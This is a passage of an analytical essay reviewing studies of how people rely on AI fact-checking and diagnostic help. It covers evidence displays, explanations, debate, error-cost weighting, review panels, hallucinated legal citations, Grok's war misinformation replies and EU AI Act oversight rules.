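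The harm from showing reasoning with a verdict is better established. It was highly significant in the main experiment (p < 0.001) and again when the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of ratings right. Unlike the rewards in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance. People who saw evidence scored 72.4% with the bonus and unaided people scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

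### How the routed total reached 91.3%

The second wave didn't collect enough ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. The unaided majority in the first wave had scored 71.3%. Using the new votes therefore added about two points to the accuracy of the whole system:

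0.146 × (84.5 − 71.3) = 1.9 percentage points

This raised the routed total from 89.3% to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The increase was statistically significant, but it doesn't show how much the evidence contributed, because the new run was open to everyone who had taken part before. The first-wave raters had no AI help, but they also had less practice.

A third wave makes it possible to estimate the effect of practice. By then, unaided individuals scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system when people's majority vote settled those sentences:

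| Help for the people judging low-confidence sentences | Routed total |
|---|---|
| First wave: none | 89.3% |
| Rerun with experienced raters: quoted evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave: none | 90.3% |
| Third wave: quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave: evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Third wave: evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Unaided raters in the third wave achieved half of the two-point gain, even though each sentence received fewer ratings than in the rerun. Among raters recruited at the same time, the evidence added only 0.2 points. The second wave suggests a larger benefit for less practised people, about 0.9 points overall (six points on 14.6% of the sentences). The evidence probably accounts for between 0.2 and 0.9 of the two points, and practice for much of the rest.

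This estimate is rough. The third-wave raters had more practice than those in the rerun, and more capable raters may have been more likely to return. Some had used the assistant before and may have learned from it what good evidence looks like. If so, part of the apparent effect of practice is a delayed benefit of the AI's help.

Majority voting also raised accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 75.1% to 84.5%, a larger gain than the evidence produced in any wave. If only one person with evidence had judged each sentence, the routed total would have been about 89.8%, close to the 89.7% that practised individuals reached without help in the third wave. A newsroom that assigns one checker to each claim shouldn't expect 91.3%.

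The fullest display lowered people's accuracy once they had improved at the task. In the third wave, individuals who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 70.0% on the 280 sentences, significantly below the 74.1% of unaided raters. Anyone choosing a display should therefore test it on people with as much practice as its eventual users, and test it again as those users improve.

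### Explanations and links in a chatbot's answer

Many chatbots give an answer, a paragraph of explanation and some links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these parts separately with 308 people. Each person used a fictional assistant called Theta to help answer eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity supplied the links.

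| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.0 minute |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.1 minutes |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.3 minutes |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.4 minutes |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but added about 20 seconds per question.

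When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants answered correctly. The main experiment had no unaided group, so the researchers could compare the displays only with one another.

People clicked at least one link on only 22% to 28% of the questions that included links, so it is unclear whether they benefited from reading the sources or just from seeing that they existed. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the credibility of the linked sources may have mattered more than their contents.

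Links without an explanation improved accuracy on wrong answers by 10 points. If links had worked only by making the answer look credible, people should have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. People who clicked could account for the 10-point gain if reading the sources made them about 36 points more accurate. Forty-five participants also wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. It seems more likely that a minority of people gained a lot from reading the sources, although some may have learned enough from the link text alone.

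People were also more accurate when a wrong explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This supports a similar finding by Si and colleagues. Designers can't rely on an AI to contradict itself when it is wrong, but they could have software look for contradictions and point them out.

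### Adding the AI's argument to the evidence

Three experiments allow a comparison between showing people evidence and also showing them the AI's argument. The first row below comes from Si and colleagues, the second from Jain and colleagues and the third from Kim and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Task | Evidence | Evidence and the AI's argument | Break-even AI accuracy |
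|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | 79% / 54% | 87% / 43% | 58% |
| Sentences on which the AI was unsure | 79% / 64% | 86% / 45% | 74% |
| Difficult factual questions | 73% / 32% | 80% / 23% | 57% |

In all three experiments, adding the argument made people 7 or 8 points more accurate when the AI was right and 9 to 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The experiments differed in some ways. In the third, for instance, people saw the AI's answer in both conditions, and the evidence consisted of links. But the similar pattern across different models and tasks is more convincing than any one result.

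Adding the argument improves people's overall accuracy when the AI's accuracy is above the figure in the break-even column. The DeepMind group tested sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, below the break-even point of 74%, so people were more accurate with quoted evidence alone. With an AI that is right on 98% of claims, the argument would usually be worth including. If R and W stayed the same as in the third experiment, people would be right on about 79% of questions with links and an explanation, and about 73% with links alone.

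An assistant could show its argument when it is likely to be right and only the evidence when it is unsure. In the third wave of their study, Jain and colleagues varied the kind of help with the AI's confidence, but this did no better than using a single kind throughout. On the sentences where the AI was highly confident, it was more accurate alone than people were with its help. The approach may still be useful in a tool where people make the final decision on every claim, as most readers do with chatbots.

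All three experiments used models that newer ones have replaced: GPT-3.5, a trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ChatGPT and Perplexity running GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. In the third experiment, the researchers got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify a wrong answer, so these may differ from the explanations it gives when it makes a mistake by itself. The break-even points need measuring again for each new model, because people may respond differently to its arguments.

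### Getting people to read the evidence

Evidence helps only if people look at it. Warren and colleagues put two documents on the same page as the AI's verdict, and each opened there with a click. Of the 208 people they asked to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

This rate is much higher than the rate for the links in Theta's answers. Easier access to the documents probably explains only part of the difference, because participants also had up to five minutes per claim and were asked to imagine that they would be publishing their assessments. A trial that randomly gave some people links and others the same text on the page would show how much the layout matters.

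Along with the AI's verdict, one group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a certainty percentage. Without a written explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one. People may have used the explanations as a substitute for reading the evidence.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research:

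| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Certainty percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

None of the differences between explanations was significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people also have the evidence, which seems to conflict with the previous three experiments. These explanations pointed to specific passages, which may have made them easier to check. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even if all the judgements were independent, giving reasons for the verdict could have lowered the use of wrong verdicts by as much as 4 points or raised it by as much as 12, compared with showing the percentage alone.

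The choice also measures something different from accuracy, because someone who decides to do more research has avoided accepting a wrong verdict but hasn't yet found the right one. Early participants had to choose between true and false, and they concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task. Ignoring the AI in favor of the documents is a problem for a study of explanations, but a designer may want people to do this when the AI is unsure.

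The certainty percentage influenced people even though it didn't help them. They used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often. Some percentages were also hard to interpret. The AI called a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty, but if that had been an ordinary probability, "true" would have been the better answer.

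*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* appears to describe the same experiment, since it reports an identical correlation between trust and reliance and quotes the same participant. The two therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Whether explanations help journalists

The best display may also depend on who uses it. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate eight news articles before and after seeing a simulated AI's rating. The AI rated six of the articles correctly. One version of the AI showed only the rating, another also highlighted relevant and emotional passages, and a third added a written explanation.

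| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

Crowdworkers who used an AI that scored 75% improved and outperformed the AI, while journalists gained almost nothing. In the DeepMind study, practised raters similarly stopped benefiting from evidence. A tool that helps the general public may therefore be of little use to professional fact-checkers.

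Crowdworkers' accuracy came closest to the journalists' when both groups saw written explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but only ten journalists used that version, so the two groups may still have differed in accuracy. People wrote the explanations using material from fact-checking sites, and the researchers describe them as an idealised version of what a future AI might produce. A real AI's explanations could be less helpful.

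On the two articles that the AI rated wrongly, both groups became less accurate after seeing its rating, although journalists followed it less than crowdworkers did. The researchers had chosen one clearly true article and one clearly false one so that the AI's errors would be easier to spot. Errors on more ambiguous articles could mislead people more. Two articles are also too few to estimate W reliably.

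A later paper, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), reaches the more cautious conclusion that explanations made the tool seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve accuracy. Results also varied more from person to person with written explanations. The paper reports the same recruitment figures and many of the same test statistics as the earlier one, so it isn't an independent trial. It does show that asking users which display they find most useful is a poor way to choose the one that makes them most accurate.

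### Arguments for both sides

The assistant can also show the best argument for a claim beside the best argument against it. In the DeepMind study's debate condition, people saw two outputs, each with its own evidence, reasoning and verdict. They scored 64.9% overall, significantly lower than people who saw only quoted evidence, who scored 73.3%. People who saw the debate were not significantly more or less accurate than unaided people, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong.

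Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest display. They also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the debate included only one argument for each side, with no rebuttals. The result is a reason to avoid this debate design, but a better one might help.

Two-sided explanations worked better in Si and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw them did better than the unaided group whether the AI was right or wrong. This may be because participants weren't allowed to search the web, so the arguments gave them information they couldn't otherwise get. In the DeepMind study, even the unaided group could look for evidence on both sides.

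This fits the earlier research that Jain and colleagues review, in which debate helped when the debaters had information the person judging them lacked, but brought little benefit when everyone had the same information. Extra rounds of argument didn't improve the results. Debate may therefore be more useful for a claim that depends on a long court judgment than for one a reader can settle with a quick search.

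The DeepMind sentences came from chatbot answers on ordinary subjects, so they don't show whether debate would help with politically contested claims, where a reader may reject a single verdict but consider an argument from their own side. Giving both sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one may also mislead people into thinking the question is open. This could help to explain why Si and colleagues' participants rejected correct verdicts more often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

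### Checking a claim step by step

An assistant can also guide people through a claim one part at a time, as in the experiment by He and colleagues. This could help someone notice that the evidence supports only the first half of a sentence. Jain and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off, because guiding people this way can reduce blind over-reliance but may make them reject correct advice more often.

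The extra steps also take effort, and having to consider each document's usefulness lowered accuracy in that experiment. By contrast, the DeepMind assistant selected the evidence and left people to decide how to use it. A sensible design would divide the claim into parts and put the relevant quotation beside each one, without making people rate every document. None of these experiments tested that combination, so a designer should compare it with a plain list of quotations before adopting it.

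### When the evidence misleads

Quoted evidence is not fully neutral, because the AI chooses what to quote. In the DeepMind study, the evidence came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, people saw passages the AI had selected while reaching it. They were still right 64% of the time in these cases, so many of the passages must have been harmless or even useful. A stronger model could mislead people more often if it found more persuasive evidence for its mistakes.

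The DeepMind software also checked that every quotation appeared word for word on the web page. This prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. For example, the windmill claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without repaying the energy used to build it. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a longer passage. According to the original passage, a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. An assistant that quoted only the part about badly placed windmills would mislead its readers even though the quotation was accurate.

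Warren and colleagues found that their participants were fairly alert to this kind of problem, but warn that it would be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents. An assistant can help readers spot it by showing the text around each quotation and including the strongest passage against its own verdict. Unlike a full debate, this adds only a few sentences.

The assistant can't show the right source if its search missed it. When Si and colleagues' software missed a sentence that people needed, the passages it did find were still on the right subject, so readers may not have noticed the gap. The assistant should therefore point out any part of a claim for which it found no evidence.

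People also need to know where a quotation comes from. Warren and colleagues hid the sources so that participants' opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. Participants tried to guess the sources from the writing style, and some treated passages with statistics as more credible, even though they couldn't tell who had produced the numbers. In Schmitt and colleagues' follow-up, about 69% of answers to a question about judging news articles mentioned the source's reputation.

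Naming the source could bring back some of the partisan reactions that people had to Grok, but hiding it leaves them with worse clues about what to trust. An assistant can reduce these reactions by quoting sources that readers with different political views are likely to accept, where such sources exist. It should also give the publication date, because an accurate quotation from an old article may no longer be true.

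## Setting the bar when errors are costly

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people checked claims as accurately on average with GPT-3.5's explanations as with Wikipedia passages, and took less time. But people who read the explanations made more of their mistakes on claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. If those mistakes do more harm than others, average accuracy is the wrong measure and the passages may be the better choice.

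### Giving errors different costs

Suppose an error costs 1 on a claim the AI got right and c on a claim it got wrong. The average cost per claim is then

p × (1 − R) + c × (1 − p) × (1 − W)

When c is 1, this weighted error rate equals the ordinary error rate. When the AI is 78% accurate, the weighted error rate is 0.101 + 0.143c for explanations and 0.164 + 0.101c for passages. The two are equal when c is about 1.5. If c is 5, so that an error on a claim the AI got wrong counts five times as much as any other error, the rate is 18% lower for passages than for explanations.

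The table gives the value of c above which each alternative beats explanations:

| Alternative to explanations | AI right on 78% of claims | AI right on 98% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 1.5 | 21 |
| Two-sided explanations | 2.4 | 33 |
| No help | 6.6 | 91 |

A more accurate AI raises these values because it gives people fewer wrong verdicts to follow. The last column assumes that people respond to the better AI as they did to GPT-3.5. A weight of 21 is plausible, since a false accusation of fraud could easily harm a newspaper more than 21 times as much as a wrong date.

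The figure of 1.5 is rough. People who read explanations had an 8-point advantage when the AI was right (standard error about 5 points) and a 19-point disadvantage when it was wrong (standard error about 8.5 points). Shifting both by one standard error can lower the break-even weight to 0.4 or raise it to 4.4. Still, the calculation shows that a modest difference in how harmful the errors are can reverse the choice between two tools with nearly the same accuracy.

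### When the AI's errors deserve a higher weight

A patient who takes the wrong dose suffers the same harm whether they ignored correct advice from the AI or followed incorrect advice, so setting c above 1 needs a reason.

One possible reason is that the AI tends to fail on the claims that matter most, such as reports from a disaster, where sources are scarce and people act quickly. Testers can check this by asking experts who haven't seen the AI's verdicts to rate how harmful a mistake on each claim would be. If the ratings average 6 for the claims the AI got wrong and 2 for the rest, c is 3.

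Scale is another reason. One person's faulty memory misleads that person and perhaps a few friends, but a chatbot can give the same wrong verdict to everyone who asks. People who would normally correct one another may then all make the same mistake.

In other cases, ignoring the AI when it is right does more harm than following it when it is wrong. Suppose ten of the 78 correct verdicts in every 100 claims are warnings, for example that a supposed cure is poisonous, and that ignoring one does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. If people treat warnings like other correct verdicts, explanation readers will ignore 1.3 of them and passage readers 2.1. The weight at which passages become the better choice then rises from 1.5 to 3.2. For a tool that mainly gives warnings, a display that makes people more sceptical of every verdict could do more harm than good.

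Where testers have the resources, they should estimate the harm from errors on each claim separately, asking what would happen if someone wrongly believed it and what would happen if someone wrongly rejected it. For example, a person who wrongly believes the claim that a drug is safe may be poisoned, and one who wrongly rejects it may go without treatment. The single weight c is a shortcut for testers who know only which verdicts were wrong.

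### Why adding reviewers can make things worse

When errors have serious consequences, organisations often have more people check each claim. This works badly if they all read the same misleading explanation.

If 11 people read GPT-3.5's explanation for a claim it got wrong and then judge the claim independently, each with a 35% chance of being right, the chance that at least six are right is only about 15%. A majority vote amplifies the more common answer, which here is the AI's mistake.

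| | One explanation reader | Majority of 11 | One passage reader | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87% | 99.9% | 79% | 98.5% |
| AI wrong | 35% | 15% | 54% | 61% |
| Overall | 76% | 81% | 74% | 90% |

The panel of explanation readers is more accurate on average than one reader, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick it. But it almost never overrules the AI, and once c exceeds about 2.3 it costs more than one reader working alone. The panel of passage readers does far better, although a single passage reader is slightly less accurate than a single explanation reader.

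These numbers assume that readers err independently and that every wrong verdict is equally hard to catch, but real reviewers often share a background and consult the same websites. Errors can also vary in difficulty. If readers have a 60% chance of catching each error in one half of the AI's errors and a 10% chance for each in the other half, the average is still 35%, but a majority of 11 catches about 38% of all the errors. The panel helps with the easier errors but is nearly useless on the harder ones. Testers should look at how many people catch each error, as well as at the average.

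An organisation could also hold back a verdict if either of two reviewers objects. With reviewers who read explanations, this would stop 58% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 35% for one reviewer, but it would also hold back 24% of the correct ones. If any one of 11 reviewers could block a verdict, 99% of the wrong verdicts and 78% of the correct ones would be stopped. A veto therefore makes sense where delay does little harm and a published mistake does a lot. Where a late warning is dangerous, a veto could be worse than having one reviewer.

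Giving some reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict or argument would address the cause more directly, because their mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's.

### Wrong advice in medicine

We need evidence from high-stakes work to judge whether trusting a wrong verdict can be catastrophic. The best experimental evidence on how professionals respond to wrong advice comes from medicine.

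The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
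|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These figures don't include readings without a suggestion, so part of the drop could come from harder images. The researchers also chose the 30% error rate, and radiologists might respond differently to a real tool that made fewer mistakes.

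In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable without the markings, but only 23.3% when they saw them. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% both times. Such false alarms could lead to needless tests and worry, though the study measured only the ratings.

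Chatbots can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received this training as part of a 20-hour course. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

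Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the planted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below its unaided level.

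*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial, with 72 doctors, of a possible remedy. The doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three models from different developers or model families produced the ratings, which may have reduced the problem of shared errors. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

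These experiments measured wrong judgements that could harm patients if no later test or colleague corrected them, not harm itself. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, for example, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists usually caught these hallucinations, so most were near misses, and cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. However, the count relies on doctors' reports, so it may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

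There is little evidence from real patients. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four relevant studies, all of rule-based software rather than machine learning. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to self-diagnosis questions were correct, but notes that the researchers didn't measure actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment.

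### Invented citations in court

Unchecked AI output has already caused some harm in law. Lawyers can check whether the cases cited in a court filing exist and support its argument, but people have repeatedly filed AI-generated citations without doing so.

Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on such hallucinated material. It also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI, and he doesn't think there are many cases overall.

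Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from before 2026. But the database had only 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, Charlotin found more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

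The total isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed. In most of the cases it includes, a judge or an opponent caught the mistake, often before it affected a ruling, and many ended with just a warning. The cases still took up the court's time, and some led to fines.

In a few cases the mistake made it into a ruling. Charlotin's database records that in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*, where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on hallucinated material. In April, a court in Québec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist.

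Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a more prominent case, about Mississippi's restrictions on teaching diversity in public schools. A law clerk used an AI tool to help draft a temporary order against the restrictions. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted the legislation and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction that followed the order and gave the case to another judge. The people who had sought the injunction lost its protection, at least for a time. The appeals court also criticised how the judge had applied the law, so the AI's errors may not have been the only reason for its decision.

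Neither legal training nor specialist software prevents these mistakes. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in a web search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

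Checking that a source exists catches only some errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case was invented, in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case, and in 20% it contained a false quotation. A reviewer has to read the decision to catch the last two kinds.

### Grok and the Israel-Iran war

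In wars, the stakes are high and the evidence is poor. In June 2025, after Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). DFRLab, which studies online disinformation, collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict.

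Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users), 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% counting replies that placed the damage at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but some replies still called the footage real.

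Grok was more careful with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

DFRLab measured what Grok wrote, but not how many people believed the wrong replies or whether anyone acted on them. Someone with family near the airport could have made a dangerous decision because of a wrong reply, but the study contains no evidence that anyone did.

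Together, the three fields support a weaker version of the catastrophe premise. Wrong AI output has led professionals to make serious mistakes in tests, and it has contributed to court orders that other judges had to undo. None of these cases shows a catastrophe caused by a wrong verdict from an AI fact-checker, but a few small trials and an incomplete list of court cases could easily miss a rare disaster. An organisation should still base its estimate of the harm from an error on what that error could do in its own work, including the chance that someone will catch it in time.

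### Harm from ignoring correct help

The clearest evidence that AI help can go to waste comes from members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose among five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

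The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the whole description. In conversations with people, the models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. But people included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so they used at most about half of the correct suggestions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

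This is under-reliance, but distrust may not have been the main cause. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. People also often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

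Both the chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent the medical problem was. Bean and colleagues reported underestimates and overestimates separately because underestimates delay treatment, while overestimates send people to hospital unnecessarily. The chatbots also made errors. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

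The study shows that a tool can contain the right answer and still leave its users worse informed than a web search would. It did not measure harm to patients or the accuracy of current chatbots, because its problems were fictional and the models date from 2024.

A trial with medical students suggests how much people can lose by refusing an AI's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. A student who had the model but dismissed its advice would presumably have done about as badly as those without it.

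Neither study shows a real patient being harmed because someone distrusted the AI. Such harm is also harder to find than an invented citation, because a false case name stays in the court record, while usually nobody writes it down when someone dismisses a chatbot's correct diagnosis. Comparing known incidents would therefore make over-reliance look more common than under-reliance, even if both did equal damage.

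### An acceptance test

An organisation can use these points to decide whether a tool is good enough for a particular job. It should set the pass marks before it sees the results, because almost any tool can pass if someone decides afterwards how serious each kind of error is.

The basic measure is cost-weighted loss, which is the average harm per claim from people's errors. The organisation should compare the loss with the new tool to the loss with the best available alternative, which may be quoted passages rather than no help. Since people often disagree about how heavily to weight errors, the organisation should also report the break-even weight, at which the two losses are equal. If the tool has the lower loss at every weight between 1 and 10, people don't need to agree on whether the right weight is 3 or 5.

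People's accuracy on claims the AI gets wrong (W) needs its own pass mark, because a very accurate AI can have a low average loss and still mislead people badly when it fails. One reasonable rule is that W may not fall more than 5 points below unaided accuracy on the same claims. GPT-3.5's explanations, which lowered W by 14 points, would probably fail. If a tool does no harm, a study needs about 1,200 judgements of AI errors in each arm for an 80% chance of confirming this to within 5 points, or about 300 for a 10-point margin. Oversampling the AI's errors makes these numbers easier to reach.

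The organisation should then look at the worst-affected group. In the aneurysm study, false AI findings lowered the share of scans rated unremarkable by an average of 18 percentage points across the three levels of experience, but the fall was 40 points among inexperienced readers and zero among the most experienced. A hospital that relied on the average would underestimate the risk on a night when only junior staff were working.

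But small groups can look bad by chance. If a tool has no effect on any of ten groups, and the measured change in each has a standard error of 9 points, then on average the worst group will appear to lose about 14 points. Testers should therefore choose a few groups in advance, based on who will use the tool, and recruit enough people in each.

Finally, the organisation needs a limit on rare, very costly failures. Here a failure should mean that a dangerous error gets through the whole process, including any editor or second reviewer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be

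0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. No failures in 300 trials therefore supports a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If one failure does occur, the limit for 300 trials rises to about 1.6%, and the organisation would need about 475 trials with only that failure to get it back to 1%.

When all 300 trials involve AI errors, the 1% limit applies only to claims the AI gets wrong. For an AI that errs on 2% of claims, that means at most one failure in 5,000 claims. This may be fine for a small newsroom, but a chatbot that checks a million claims a month could produce 200 failures. The trials should also cover many different errors. Even then, the limit doesn't hold against someone who searches for claims that make the system fail.

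A tool may pass for sports results and fail for medical claims, so an organisation may need different rules for different uses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems address automation bias directly. Under these rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations. They must also enable those people to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

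The duties for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as August 2, 2028.

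A chatbot that checks news for ordinary readers doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A similar system could be covered if, for example, it were part of a medical device, so the intended use matters more than the technology.

The quoted duties also require much less than the acceptance test. They concern whether people can remain aware of automation bias, and they don't limit how often people may follow a wrong verdict. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in using AI critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. To know whether its oversight works, a provider would have to measure W.

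Article 14 has a stricter rule for biometric identification, such as matching a face to a name. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Like the veto described earlier, this rule lets either reviewer stop a mistake. It works best if the second person doesn't know what the first decided and has evidence besides the AI's match.

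## Testing again after release

A trial measures the AI's accuracy (p), people's accuracy when the AI is right (R) and their accuracy when it is wrong (W), and combines them to predict how accurate people will be with the AI. All three can change after release, because users gain or lose skill, developers update the model, and people check claims that differ from those in the test set.

### Practised users in the DeepMind study

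For the third wave of the DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues used the same assistant and sentences and recruited from the same pool of raters, but the users had changed. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of the 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, so they made about 30% fewer errors.

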